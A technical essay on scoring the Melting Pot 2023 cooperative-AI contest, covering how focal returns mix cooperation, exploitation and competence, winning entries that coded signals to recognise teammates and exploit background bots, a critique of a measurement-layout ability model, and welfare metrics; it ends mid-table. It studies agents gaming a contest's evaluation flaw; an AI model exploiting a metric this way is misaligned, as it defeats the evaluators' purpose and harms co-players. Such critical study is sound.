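However evaluators average or rank focal returns, the result does not show how a population earned its points. A high focal return has three plausible explanations:

- The focal players cooperated. They and the bots produced more reward together, and the focal players got part of the gain.
- The focal players exploited the bots. They took reward that the bots would otherwise have collected, or lived off work that the bots did.
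- The focal players were competent at the game itself. They found short paths, aimed well or claimed walls quickly, and would have done so next to anyone.

An evaluator can partly separate cooperation, exploitation and competence by looking at the bots' return and at scenarios that need no cooperation. In Territory: Rooms SC 3, for example, one focal player shares the map with eight bots that do nothing.

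| Explanation | Bots' return, compared with the same bots beside other focal players | Focal return where cooperation isn't needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | higher | ordinary |
| Exploitation | lower | high beside bots that give unconditionally, ordinary beside idle bots |
| Competence | lower where players compete for the same apples or walls, higher where they share rewards | high |

The bots' return alone does not show whether a high score comes from exploitation or competence. Other players get fewer apples whether a player harvests quickly or chases them out of the orchard. The same population may also cooperate in one scenario and exploit its co-players in another.

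### A visit to seven cooperators

In Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, exploitation alone can produce a top score. Eight players collect green resources, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. When one player zaps another, each receives a reward based on the resources both hold.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

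In SC 0, one focal player visits seven bots that always cooperate. If the focal player cooperates with a bot, both earn 3, for a total of 6. If it defects, it earns 5 and the bot earns 0, for a total of 5. Defection therefore raises the focal return by two thirds and lowers the total by a sixth. Agapiou and colleagues say that unconditional defection earns the highest possible reward here.

The rewards in the actual game are less extreme because players hold mixtures. After each encounter a player's inventory resets to one resource of each colour, and the red share of the inventory is the weight on defection. Suppose the visitor then picks up five red resources and the bot five green ones. The visitor defects with weight 6/7, the bot cooperates with weight 6/7, and the visitor earns

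$$\frac{(1 \cdot 6)\,3 + (1 \cdot 1)\,0 + (6 \cdot 6)\,5 + (6 \cdot 1)\,1}{49} = \frac{204}{49} \approx 4.16,$$

while the bot earns 0.59. Had the visitor picked up five green resources, both would have earned 2.84. Defection still helps the visitor and still lowers the total, from 5.67 to 4.76. Cooperating is also slower, because seven bots are already competing for the green resources, which often run out.

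The upper reference in this scenario is therefore a selfish best response. An exploiter trains on its own return, so if training succeeds, it learns to defect. Suppose, with invented figures, that an episode has 20 encounters and the random agent returns 20. A full defector returns 100 and sets the top of the scale, and a full cooperator returns 60 and scores

$$\frac{60 - 20}{100 - 20} = 0.5.$$

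A cooperator can raise that score only by taking more from the bots. The contest's range, set by the best and worst baselines, has the same problem because the best baseline is the one with the highest focal return.

Agapiou and colleagues add that a focal player can't know it is among unconditional cooperators, and the other scenarios are meant to make indiscriminate defection a bad policy. Here are four ways to play in three of them:

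- An unconditional cooperator always cooperates.
- An unconditional defector always defects.
- A conditional cooperator cooperates with everyone except players it knows to be defectors.
- An in-group player cooperates with members of its own population and defects on everyone else.

The table gives the average reward per encounter, with the focal players' reward first and the bots' second. It assumes that all pairs meet equally often, that everyone commits fully to one colour, and that the conditional cooperator has already identified the defectors.

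| Focal policy | SC 0: 1 focal, 7 cooperators | SC 1: 7 focal, 1 cooperator | SC 2: 6 focal, 2 defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 3.00 / 3.00 | 3.00 / 3.00 | 2.14 / 4.43 |
| Unconditional defector | 5.00 / 2.57 | 1.57 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Conditional cooperator | 3.00 / 3.00 | 3.00 / 3.00 | 2.43 / 1.00 |
| In-group player | 5.00 / 2.57 | 3.29 / 0.00 | 2.43 / 1.00 |

Unconditional defection does badly when focal players meet each other. The in-group policy does at least as well as every other policy in all three scenarios, and its advantage over the conditional cooperator comes entirely from bots that never harmed another player.

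SC 3 to 5 contain reciprocators, which cooperate until someone defects on them and then defect for the rest of the episode. Against the least forgiving kind, a focal player that meets the same bot $k$ times earns $3k$ by cooperating and $5 + (k - 1)$ by defecting. Defecting earns more if they meet once, the same if they meet twice, and less if they meet three or more times. An episode lasts about 2,000 steps on average, and both players leave the game for 50 steps after each encounter, so a lone focal player meets each of its seven bots fewer than six times even if it spends no time collecting. The punishment for defecting is more severe than this calculation shows, because a provoked bot also defects on the other bots, which then become defectors too.

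### The contest's definition and its formula

Trivedi and colleagues give a working definition of cooperative intelligence. An agent has it to the extent that it can "achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare" across many different settings and co-players. The quantity they compute is

$$CI(F) = \int \bar{R}\big(F(\mathcal{M}) \mid S\big)\, dP(S),$$

where $F$ is the training method, $F(\mathcal{M})$ the focal population it produces on substrate $\mathcal{M}$, $S$ a scenario and $P$ a distribution over scenarios.

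The return $\bar{R}$ stands for achieving goals, and the average over $P$ stands for the range of environments and co-players. Nothing in the formula stands for promoting social welfare. With $m$ focal players, $n$ bots and a background per-capita return of $\bar{B}$, the social welfare of an episode is

$$w = m\bar{R} + n\bar{B},$$

and the formula keeps $\bar{R}$ and drops $n\bar{B}$. In Prisoner's Dilemma SC 0 the dropped term covers seven of the eight players.

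The organizers expected to cover the gap by admitting only scenarios in which an agent can serve both itself and the group. But these scenarios don't require it to do both. A visitor to seven cooperators can earn a decent return by cooperating, and it earns more by defecting. The focal return could substitute for the definition only in scenarios where a population can't raise its own return without raising everyone's. SC 0, one of the public scenarios in the contest's development phase, doesn't meet that condition.

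The organizers also assumed that agents trained by reinforcement learning would not exploit the difference between focal players and bots. That assumption is plausible for agents that have only trained with each other, since they get no reward for treating bots differently. It does not hold for an agent whose developer programs it to treat bots differently.

The 2024 Concordia contest, which several of the same organizers ran, used a stricter condition. Smith and colleagues restrict their protocol to scenarios in which a focal agent does well if, and only if, it takes the opportunities for mutual gain. The designers also divide the possible strategies into cooperative and non-cooperative ones, and the score is instead the proportion of players in the scenario that play jointly cooperative strategies. A visitor that defected on seven cooperators would lose points under this rule. But the designers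 must decide in advance what cooperation looks like, which is easy in a Prisoner's Dilemma but harder in Clean Up, where a player that only eats may be a free rider or may be doing what the group needs.

### What the contest entries did

After the 2023 contest, Trivedi and colleagues compared focal and background returns for the twelve best submissions and watched videos of them in various scenarios. Submissions with high focal returns often left the background bots with low returns, and this problem was worse among hard-coded submissions than among those trained by reinforcement learning.

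The winning entry, by the team Marlshmallows, was a set of hand-written rules for each substrate. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes how it worked in Territory: Rooms, where nine players start in separate rooms, paint walls to claim them and can remove each other permanently by zapping twice. Each focal agent opened with a fixed routine of turning and firing its claiming beam, and treated any neighbour that didn't do the same as a bot. Focal agents also fired the beam whenever they saw a player for the first time, and they classed anyone who fired it more than eight times as a bot, since there were only eight other players to signal to. From step 70, the agents broke through walls to reach territory that was unclaimed or belonged to bots. They avoided squares that a bot could hit and took advantage of the delay before it could fire again.

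The contest's rules allowed agents to communicate only through their actions in the game, so these signals were legal. Other leading teams had similar ideas.

| Team | Method | How it treated its own agents and others |
|---|---|---|
| Marlshmallows | hand-written rules | beam signals in Territory; a line-up in Clean Up to assign roles |
| Rookie | learning plus preset strategies | planned to mark its agents by painting only the middle of each wall in Territory, and by turning blue in Allelopathic Harvest |
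| monkey_king | hand-written rules | a line-up in Clean Up to count teammates; in Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation until repeated defections |
| MeltingTeam | reinforcement learning | thought it ideal to cooperate with focal players and defect on bots, but could not tell them apart from the images, so trained agents that always cooperate |
| Tess-v1 | reinforcement learning with custom rewards | no recognition method described; in Territory, +1 for removing a player and +0.75 for capturing a wall |

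Three of these five teams built a way to recognize their own agents, and a fourth wanted one. They were aiming for something close to the in-group policy, although monkey_king's agents cooperated with strangers in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The last row shows that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee mild behaviour either. Agents rewarded more for removing a player than for capturing a wall are likely to be aggressive.

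The winner didn't follow the in-group policy everywhere. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, its agents went for red resources when they could see any and started an encounter once they held two of one colour. If two such agents met with two red resources each, each would earn 1.69, compared with 2.69 if both had collected green. Trivedi and colleagues note that the team did poorly on this substrate.

They illustrate the behaviour they object to with an episode of Territory in which two focal agents remove the only bot and then share the land. Removing a player earns a high reward because removed players never return and their walls become free to claim. Each painted wall yields 0.01 points per step on average, so a wall held for 800 steps is worth about 8 points.

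A second example is a Clean Up scenario where the bots clean if a focal agent starts cleaning. The focal agents line up to identify each other, start the bots cleaning, then leave to eat apples for the rest of the episode. Trivedi and colleagues don't consider this necessarily antisocial.

They conclude that rule-based policies overfit to the focal return more than learned ones do. Overfitting was easy in the contest because the games had fairly simple rules, so a developer could watch a policy play, find where it lost points and adjust the code. They suggest that trained models might have had the advantage in games with more complicated rules.

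This evidence comes from twelve submissions from a final of 23 teams, stills from two scenarios, and five teams' accounts of their own methods. Trivedi and colleagues selected the twelve by focal return, so the comparison can't show how focal and background returns are related across the whole field. It also doesn't establish what the same bots would have earned beside less successful focal players.

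Some of the winner's success probably came from competence. Its agents searched for shortest paths and kept out of range of opponents, which helps no matter who the co-players are. Tešić and colleagues also found that the higher-scoring entries did better in scenarios that didn't require prosocial behavior.

### Where taking advantage is a fair reply

Agapiou and colleagues designed several scenarios in which focal players are meant to exploit the bots. They write that in Clean Up SC 0, where the bots are altruists, focal players can maximize social welfare only by eating, because unpicked apples benefit nobody. The bots' return will be low whichever focal players join them. In SC 7, two focal players join five suspicious reciprocators, which keep each other cleaning once they have started. The focal players can then safely free ride, which is more or less what the agents in the contest's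 Clean Up example did.

In Territory: Rooms SC 2 and SC 3, the bots never claim a wall and so earn nothing, which means that removing one cannot lower its return. For the similar Territory: Open SC 3, Agapiou and colleagues say that it is rational for a focal player to claim all the resources if it has removed the motionless bots at the start. The two public Territory: Rooms scenarios with a single bot contain either an aggressor or a bot that does nothing. If the bot in the contest's Territory example was one of these, removing it was either self-defence or did not reduce its reward. The episode would be clear evidence of exploitation only if the bot was harmless and would otherwise have earned reward.

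The choice of baseline can also decide whether the bots look exploited. In a hypothetical episode of Clean Up SC 7, the focal players get the bots to clean, and earn 200 apples each while the bots earn 50 each. Compared with an episode where nobody cleans and all seven players earn close to 0, the bots gain about 50 apples each. Compared with one where everyone takes turns and earns 120, the bots lose 70 each, and the group earns 650 apples instead of 840.

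A strategy that exploits others can help keep a group cooperating. *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation* (2026) simulates populations whose mix of strategies evolves, including one called Hump that free-rides when others cooperate at high levels. Without Hump, unconditional defectors took over as groups grew, and cooperation fell to nearly zero. With it, cooperation and average payoffs stayed high across a much wider range of group sizes, although it slightly reduced cooperation in small groups. The winning entry's cleaners in Clean Up behaved somewhat similarly, leaving the river when they saw two or three other players in the water. But the simulated result depends on strategies spreading or dying out over generations, and Melting Pot's bots are fixed, so it doesn't show that free riding helped anyone in the contest.

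### Prosocial agents and defectors

Cooperation also includes resisting defectors, so a population that fails to do this may deserve a low score. The 2021 baselines are dated but illustrate this. In Stag Hunt, where players gain by coordinating on a risky choice, and in Bach or Stravinsky, where they must agree on one of two options, prosocial versions of OPRE and A3C did about as well among themselves as the selfish versions did. In the test scenarios, the prosocial versions scored closer to random. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had trained only with partners who cooperated, so they learned only to cooperate and defectors could exploit them.

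Leibo and colleagues found that, in scenarios from non-zero-sum games where focal players did not outnumber bots, the bots' per-capita return (the background return) was higher on average with the prosocial version of each algorithm. The exceptions were the chemistry and cooking games, where the prosocial agents hadn't learned to do their part. A prosocial population could therefore have a low focal return and a high background return, the reverse of the pattern among the leading contest entries.

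A population with a higher total return doesn't necessarily cooperate better. In Prisoner's Dilemma SC 2, when unconditional cooperators play with two defectors, the defectors each earn 4.43 points per encounter and the cooperators each earn 2.14. The average over all eight players is 2.71, higher than the 2.07 that conditional cooperators achieve, so the policy that rewards defectors most also has the highest social welfare. Smith and colleagues would not count this as good cooperation, because they want an agent's pattern of cooperation to resist non-cooperative strategies, remain stable where possible, and change only for a better pattern.

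In 2022, prosocial agents did best on several substrates, including Clean Up, Commons Harvest: Open and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agapiou and colleagues conclude that a successful method would need to produce agents that balance self-interest and prosociality according to the circumstances.

### Newer ways to tell the cases apart

Work from 2026 measures how agents respond to particular partners as well as how much they earn, mostly by testing language models in small games with labelled choices. *SODE* (2026) compares how often an agent cooperates with generous partners and how often it cooperates with extortionate ones, which try to come out ahead. It also measures how much less often the agent cooperates after its partner has exploited it than after both have cooperated. A conditional cooperator would show a large difference on both measures. An unconditional cooperator and an unconditional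 defector would show no difference between partners, but their overall cooperation rates would distinguish them.

An in-group player would look like an unconditional defector on these measures because it defects on every stranger. To tell the two apart, an evaluator also has to see how focal players treat each other. *M3-BENCH* (2026) adds measures of retaliation and forgiveness, computed from the sequence of moves, and reports social welfare alongside them.

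Payoff gaps between partners can also help identify exploitation. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), a paper on pairs of language models in dilemma games, reports that these gaps correlated at 0.90 with one-directional exploitation. That is largely built in, since a gap can only open in rounds where one agent cooperates and the other defects. The more useful finding is that payoffs were about equal both among pairs that mostly cooperated and among pairs that mostly defected, so equal payoffs rule out one-sided exploitation but don't indicate cooperation.

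High welfare doesn't indicate cooperation either. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) tests learning algorithms in Commons Harvest, the orchard game in which overharvesting stops regrowth. One control algorithm only rescaled each agent's own reward and used no information about the others. It achieved the best result for the worst-off agent and the highest Nash welfare, which multiplies the players' returns so that one very low return pulls it down. Competent harvesting was enough, without any preference about others' rewards, so the paper does not treat high welfare in that game as evidence of cooperation.

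Paired tests would help separate what an agent can do from what it tends to do. *Capability Is Not Propensity* (2026) uses matched prompts about civic tasks to score separately whether a language model can help people cooperate, whether it still does so under pressure to manipulate them, and whether it merely refuses. Melting Pot already contains suitable pairs, such as the unconditional cooperators of Prisoner's Dilemma SC 0 and the reciprocators of SC 3, which behave alike until someone defects on them. A population that cooperates in SC 3 and defects in SC 0 must have probed the bots first, while one that defects in both exploits whoever it meets.

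For Territory and Clean Up, evaluators could use the software's event records to count how often focal players zap bots and how often they zap each other, which would show in-group behaviour directly. A substrate registers events such as one player zapping another, and its designers can make these events depend on who the players are. Aggressive bots would need separate treatment, because focal players have good reason to zap them.

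## Estimating separate abilities from scenario scores

Comparing how a population plays in two well-chosen scenarios can show whether it exploits its co-players. Measurement layouts instead use the scores from all scenarios. An evaluator tags each scenario with its demands, such as reciprocity, and fits a statistical model that explains a population's good and bad scores by separate abilities. Tešić and colleagues applied the method to the 2023 contest.

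### Where the method comes from

Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) introduced measurement layouts in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*. In one of their examples, an agent has to fetch a reward hidden behind one of three walls. An agent that fails may not understand that hidden objects still exist, may have forgotten which wall the reward is behind, or may be unable to steer around the wall, and a single failure isn't enough to tell which. If the same agent does well on other tasks that need memory and steering, it probably failed because it doesn't understand that hidden objects still exist.

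The evaluator records what each task demands, such as how far away the reward is. The model represents each of the agent's abilities as an unknown number. A formula compares each ability with the matching demand and gives a value between 0 and 1. The model multiplies these values together because good steering doesn't help an agent that can't see. Bayesian inference then estimates which abilities would best explain the observed scores. With those estimates, the same formulas predict scores on new tasks.

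Item response theory, a standard method in educational testing, estimates each question's difficulty from a whole group's answers, so adding test-takers can change everyone's results. A measurement layout takes the difficulty from the task description instead, so it can be fitted to one entry at a time. Adding a competitor then doesn't change the estimated abilities of the others, provided the scale of the scores stays the same.

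### The model for the contest

In the contest model, each scenario either has a given tag or doesn't. Write $\delta_{ij} = 1$ if test case $i$ has tag $j$ and $\delta_{ij} = 0$ if it doesn't. There are seven tags. For each entry, Tešić and colleagues fit the following model:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\theta_j &\sim \text{Beta}(1, 1) && \text{ability } j\\
\rho &\sim \text{Beta}(5, 1) && \text{base chance}\\
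\lambda_{ij} &= (1-\delta_{ij})\,\rho + \delta_{ij}\,\theta_j && \text{local performance}\\
\Lambda_i &= \prod_{j=1}^{7} \lambda_{ij} && \text{expected score}\\
\nu &\sim \text{HalfNormal}(5) && \text{concentration}\\
p_i &\sim \text{Beta}\big(\Lambda_i \nu,\ (1-\Lambda_i)\,\nu\big) && \text{observed score}
\end{aligned}
$$

- The ability $\theta_j$ is the probability that the entry meets demand $j$. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution, so before seeing any scores the model treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely.
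- The base chance $\rho$ takes the place of an ability when a tag is absent. Its starting distribution favours high values, with a mean of 0.83, because Tešić and colleagues expect entries to do well when a scenario makes no cooperative demands.
- Local performance is a switch. It equals $\theta_j$ if the scenario has tag $j$ and $\rho$ if it doesn't.
- The product $\Lambda_i$ is the expected score. Multiplying means that a strong ability cannot make up for a weak one.
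- The observed score $p_i$ varies around $\Lambda_i$. The larger $\nu$ is, the closer the scores stay to it.

Suppose the base chance is 0.9. In a scenario with none of the seven tags, the expected score is

$$0.9^7 \approx 0.48.$$

If the scenario has one tag and the entry's matching ability is 0.5, one factor of 0.9 becomes 0.5:

$$0.9^6 \times 0.5 \approx 0.27.$$

With $\nu = 15$, the scores in the untagged scenario would have a standard deviation of about 0.12 around 0.48.

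Tešić and colleagues describe the base chance, $\rho$, as the entry's probability of success when no demands are present, but in their formula that probability is $\rho^7$. A base chance of 0.9 therefore gives an expected score of about 0.48 when no demands are present. The exponent is the number of tags the researchers kept, so with 16 tags an entry would need a base chance of 0.955 to get the same score. Burden and colleagues avoided this problem in their test of hidden objects, where an absent demand contributes a factor of 1.

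Collecting the factors shows what the abilities measure:

$$\Lambda_i = \rho^7 \prod_{j=1}^{7} \left(\frac{\theta_j}{\rho}\right)^{\delta_{ij}}.$$

The base chance $\rho$ sets the entry's score in untagged scenarios, and tag $j$ multiplies that score by $\theta_j/\rho$. The entry does worse when the tag is present if its ability $\theta_j$ is below $\rho$, and better if it is above. Doing better is an odd result, because the tag is supposed to represent a demand.

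### Tags, data and filters

Trivedi and colleagues annotated the 51 held-out scenarios with 16 yes-or-no tags. Time pressure, partner choice and ostracism appear in exactly the same scenarios, and so do teaching and sanctioning, so Tešić and colleagues kept one tag from each group, which left 13. They then dropped every tag that did not correlate negatively with the score, reasoning that a real demand should make a scenario harder. Seven tags remained: prosocial newcomers, visitor, time pressure, convention following, teaching, forgiveness and reciprocity.

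The names of two of these abilities are partly arbitrary. "Ability to sanction" would fit the data exactly as well as "ability to teach", because every scenario with either tag has both.

Tešić and colleagues averaged each scenario's 80 episodes in blocks of five. That gave 16 scores per scenario and 816 per entry, or 204 for the eight lower-scoring entries that had played only 20 episodes per scenario. A regression on 81,600 episode scores showed no trend across episodes, so averaging in blocks doesn't hide one. The researchers then rescaled the normalized scores a second time, to the range from 0 to 1, which a Beta distribution requires.

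The second rescaling matters more here than it would for an average, because the model multiplies. Suppose a tag lowers an entry's contest score from 1.2 to 0.6. The tag halves the rescaled score if the lowest score in the data is 0, but reduces it by only 35% if the lowest score is −0.5. One very bad block of episodes can therefore change the estimated abilities.

Tešić and colleagues fitted the model to 80% of each entry's blocks and predicted the scores on the rest. They measured the accuracy of the predictions with $R^2$, which is 0 for predictions no better than the entry's average score and 1 for perfect ones. They compared ability profiles only for entries with an $R^2$ above 0.25, because the tags explained too little of the other entries' scores.

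This filter is a sensible way to avoid interpreting noise, but it also removes populations that cope equally well with every kind of co-player, which evaluators would want to see. Their scores don't depend on the tags, so their $R^2$ is near 0.

### What the profiles show

Higher-scoring entries had higher base chances. The estimates run from about 0.74 to 0.85 across all 26 entries. The expected score in an untagged scenario is the base chance raised to the seventh power, so it varies more widely, from 0.12 to 0.33.

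The ability estimates show no such order. Some higher-scoring entries did better on some abilities, but lower-scoring entries often had higher estimates for reciprocity and convention following, and some had higher estimates for prosocial newcomers. Entries differed little in teaching, forgiveness and time pressure. The table compares the contest winner's best submission with one of the eight lower-scoring entries. Brackets give the range that contains 94% of the probability.

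| Parameter | Team 1, submission 3 (winner) | Team 10, submission 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Base chance | 0.84 (0.83–0.84) | 0.76 (0.75–0.77) |
| Visitor | 0.97 (0.93–1.00) | 0.54 (0.43–0.64) |
| Reciprocity | 0.42 (0.38–0.45) | 0.65 (0.55–0.76) |
| Convention following | 0.57 (0.52–0.62) | 0.73 (0.62–0.85) |
| Prosocial newcomers | 0.42 (0.30–0.55) | 0.74 (0.51–0.98) |
| Time pressure | 0.39 (0.31–0.48) | 0.66 (0.43–0.89) |
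| Teaching | 0.77 (0.61–0.93) | 0.79 (0.61–1.00) |
| Forgiveness | 0.80 (0.65–0.97) | 0.76 (0.59–0.99) |

Team 10 appears to be much better at reciprocity. But putting the estimates back into the formula gives these expected scores:

| Tags present | Team 1 | Team 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Visitor | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Convention following | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Reciprocity | 0.14 | 0.13 |
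| Reciprocity and convention following | 0.10 | 0.12 |

In a scenario that demands only reciprocity, the model still predicts a slightly higher score for the winner than for team 10. The reciprocity tag removes half of the winner's untagged score and about a seventh of team 10's, which was already low. Team 10 scores higher only when a scenario has both tags. So "lower-scoring entries have more reciprocity" means that their scores drop less in reciprocity scenarios, relative to their other results, not that they do better in those scenarios.

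An entry that plays badly everywhere benefits most from this. Suppose an agent ignores its co-players and scores 0.15 in every scenario. Its scores don't depend on the tags, so the model fits best when all seven abilities equal the base chance, which is $0.15^{1/7} \approx 0.76$. The agent would get higher estimates than the contest winner for reciprocity, convention following, prosocial newcomers and time pressure, though it has none of these abilities.

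### How well the tags predict scores

Trivedi and colleagues had already published a simpler set of profiles for eight entries. Their model had eight abilities, one for each of the four substrates and one for each of the tags resident, visitor, defense and flexibility. It passed each ability through a logistic function and included a noise term in the product.

In those profiles the winner was very good at visiting, defense and flexibility but among the worst at Prisoner's Dilemma. Team 11 scored low overall but was the best of the eight at Allelopathic Harvest. These results are easier to interpret than the later ones because anyone can check an ability called "Clean Up" against the scores on Clean Up.

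The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* compares the layout's predictions with those of two alternatives. One uses each entry's mean score as its prediction for every scenario. The other is XGBoost, a black-box method that combines many decision trees and gives no ability profile. The table shows mean squared errors on the rescaled scores, so lower is better.

| Entry | Plain mean | Measurement layout | XGBoost |
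|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 0.048 | 0.032 | 0.014 |
| Team 2 | 0.070 | 0.040 | 0.025 |
| Team 3 | 0.063 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| Team 4 | 0.071 | 0.037 | 0.026 |
| Team 5 | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| Team 6 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Team 8 | 0.027 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| Team 11 | 0.120 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| Published average | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.012 |

The layout's average error is about 40% lower than the plain mean's, and XGBoost's is half the layout's. For team 6, the layout was no better than the mean. The first column contains an error, since its eight rows average 0.055, not the reported 0.042. If team 11's 0.120 is a misprint for 0.012, the reported average is correct, but the layout loses its most impressive result.

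XGBoost also had more training data. It was trained on all eight entries together, so it could learn from seven other entries that a certain kind of scenario is hard. Each layout was fitted to the 51 scores of a single entry, minus the 10% held out for testing. The gap between the two methods therefore reflects the amount of data as well as the formula. In the later study, Tešić and colleagues fitted one layout per entry and found that XGBoost and TabPFN, a neural network built for small tables of data, did only slightly better than the layout or a linear regression.

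A linear regression did about as well, which is not surprising because, on a logarithmic scale, the layout's expected score is itself a regression with one constant and seven coefficients. The names "ability" and "base chance" are the researchers' interpretation, and good predictions can't confirm it.

The later study's test was also easier than it sounds. Each scenario supplied 16 blocks of episodes, and Tešić and colleagues held out 163 blocks for testing. Because 163 is not a multiple of 16, they can't have held out only whole scenarios. If they split the blocks at random, practically every test block came from a scenario that also supplied training blocks, and the $R^2$ values show how well the model predicts more episodes of familiar scenarios. To test whether the profiles predict results with new co-players, as they are meant to, the researchers would have to hold out all 16 blocks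 of a scenario together.

### What a high base chance can mean

In presenting their main finding, Tešić and colleagues say that some high scorers may succeed through general competence. In the discussion, they go further and consider it plausible that the leading entries owed much of their lead to scenarios where cooperating brought no benefit, and so took advantage of a flaw in the contest's evaluation. They support this with the winner's hand-written rules and note that several learning-based entries had similarly high base chances.

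Neither reading follows from the base chance alone, because an entry that is better at everything would produce the same pattern. Suppose an entry's score rises by a fifth in every scenario, tagged or not, from 0.25 to 0.30 where there are no tags. Its base chance rises from 0.820 to 0.842, and an ability of 0.600 rises to 0.616. The winner's uncertainty range is 0.011 wide for its base chance and between 0.07 and 0.32 wide for its abilities. The improvement would therefore be clear in the base chance but too small to detect in the abilities, even though the entry had improved just as much in the scenarios that demand cooperation.

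The choice of tags also makes the finding more likely. Tešić and colleagues computed the correlations on the 18 higher-scoring entries and kept the tags on which those entries did worse, which ensures that high scorers, taken together, do better where the tags are absent. The eight lower-scoring entries were not used to choose the tags, so the same tags may not be hard for them, and their profiles will tend to look flatter and therefore more "able".

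Defense, flexibility and resident mode are among the six tags that dropped out. In a scenario that has only those six tags, the model has seven factors of $\rho$ and counts the result as base chance. The winner was very good at defense and flexibility in the earlier profiles. Trivedi and colleagues introduced all 16 tags as descriptions of cooperative demands, so part of the winner's high base chance may come from skills that the contest's organizers counted as cooperative. Defending a room against an aggressor is arguably closer to competence than to cooperation, but the single parameter can't separate the two. It also reflects good navigation, easy baselines, exploiting passive bots, and any untagged form of cooperation.

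Substrates can also confound the ability estimates. Among the public scenarios, only Clean Up and Prisoner's Dilemma have reciprocating bots. If the held-out scenarios were similar, an entry that plays Prisoner's Dilemma badly for any reason will get a low estimate for reciprocity. The winner played it badly, and we can't tell from the scenario layout whether it failed to reciprocate or had a poor set of rules for that one game. The earlier model included substrates but few tags, while the later one includes more tags but no substrates. Tešić and colleagues would like to combine the two but did not have enough data.

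The model treats the 16 blocks from one scenario as 16 independent pieces of evidence about its tags, but they share the same bots and map. If only three scenarios have a certain tag and all three are hard for some other reason, running more episodes makes the estimate more precise but not more accurate. The published ranges are therefore probably too narrow. Giving each scenario its own random difficulty in the model would make them wider and more realistic.

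The evidence for gaming comes mainly from the winning entry's code and the low returns of the bots that played beside the leading teams. The base chance is compatible with that evidence but adds little to it. A more direct check would be to compare the entries' actual scores in scenarios that have none of the 16 tags, if there are enough of them. Future contests could reduce the problem by using tags that overlap less and appear in more scenarios, as Tešić and colleagues recommend. The stricter condition that Smith and colleagues set for scenarios in the 2024 Concordia contest would also leave little for a base chance to measure.

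The method was tested harder elsewhere, with mixed results. Burden and colleagues split into two teams. One invented 30 artificial agents with known strengths and weaknesses, and the other tried to work these out from the agents' scores on the hidden-object tasks. The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly and was very good at finding a single weakness in an otherwise capable agent. It failed to spot the "fraudsters", agents that followed a simple rule such as going to where they last saw the reward. The estimates were also much worse when an agent depended on something the model left out. The typical error in the estimated ability to understand hidden objects was 0.28 over all 30 agents and 0.13 over the 13 whose behaviour depended only on features in the model.

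Both weaknesses matter for the contest, where the winner followed hand-written rules and the model leaves out the substrate. Melting Pot's designers could run the same check by scripting populations with known habits, such as conditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and agents that cooperate only with their own kind. They could test these populations on the 51 scenarios, then ask a second team to identify each population from the scores and tags alone.

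## Reporting welfare and robustness beside the focal score

Tešić and colleagues estimated their ability profiles from focal returns, so the profiles don't show what the bots earned. Evaluators can measure that directly, because every test episode already yields a return for every player. Agapiou and colleagues point out that evaluators can compute secondary metrics from the same scenarios that supply the focal score.

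### Effects on the other players

The background per-capita return is the focal formula with the switch reversed. With $n$ bots,

$$\bar{B} = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-c_i)\,R_i\right].$$

The bots' score is undefined in the universalization test, which has no bots. It adds no information to the focal score at the two extremes of the suite, because bots in a zero-sum game gain exactly what the focal players lose, and everyone in a cooking game gets the same reward for a dish. Even in mixed-motive games, some bots, such as the idle ones in Territory: Rooms, earn the same score no matter who joins them.

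Background positive-income equality measures how evenly the bots share what they earn. Leibo and colleagues define it as

$$Q = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|r_i^+ - r_j^+\right|}{2n\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^+}, \qquad r_i^+ = \max(0, r_i),$$

where $r_i$ is the return of bot $i$. The fraction is the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. In episode A of the invented Clean Up episodes, the four bots collected 10, 6, 4 and 0 apples. The six pairs of bots differ by 4, 6, 10, 2, 6 and 4 apples, which add up to 32, and the double sum counts each pair twice:

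$$Q = 1 - \frac{64}{2 \cdot 4 \cdot 20} = 0.6.$$

When only one bot earns anything, $Q$ is $1/n$ by Leibo and colleagues' formula, not 0 as they write. That is 0.25 with four bots, 0.5 with two and 1 with one. $Q$ is comparable across scenarios with different numbers of bots only after rescaling to $(nQ-1)/(n-1)$, which gives 0.47 for episode A.

Other problems remain after rescaling. If no bot earns anything, the formula divides zero by zero, so episode C, in which the focal players took every apple, has no equality score. Replacing negative returns with 0 hides losses, so bots with returns of 5, 5, 5 and −50 get the same 0.75 as bots with 5, 5, 5 and 0. Leaving negative returns in can push the score below 0. Three players with returns of 30, −10 and −10 would score −1.67, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) reports values as low as −15.9 from a version of Clean Up in which cleaning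 costs a point. Equality also ignores the level of income, so four bots that get one apple each have a score of 1.

Total return, $m\bar{R} + n\bar{B}$, combines the returns of the focal players and the bots. It is zero in every zero-sum game, and its meaning depends on how many slots each group fills. With one focal player and seven bots, it mostly reflects the bots' returns, and with seven focal players and one bot, it mostly reflects the focal players' returns.

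The sum is also only one way to define welfare. Trivedi and colleagues say they used it for simplicity and name two alternatives, Nash welfare and Rawlsian welfare. The Rawlsian version looks only at the worst-off player. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a 2026 paper on game theory and reinforcement learning, calls this egalitarian welfare and writes it as $\min_i u_i$, where $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff. For Nash welfare, *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* uses a geometric mean that, for non-negative returns, is

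$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log(1+R_i)\right) - 1.$$

| Episode | Focal players' apples | Bots' apples | Total | Lowest return | Nash welfare |
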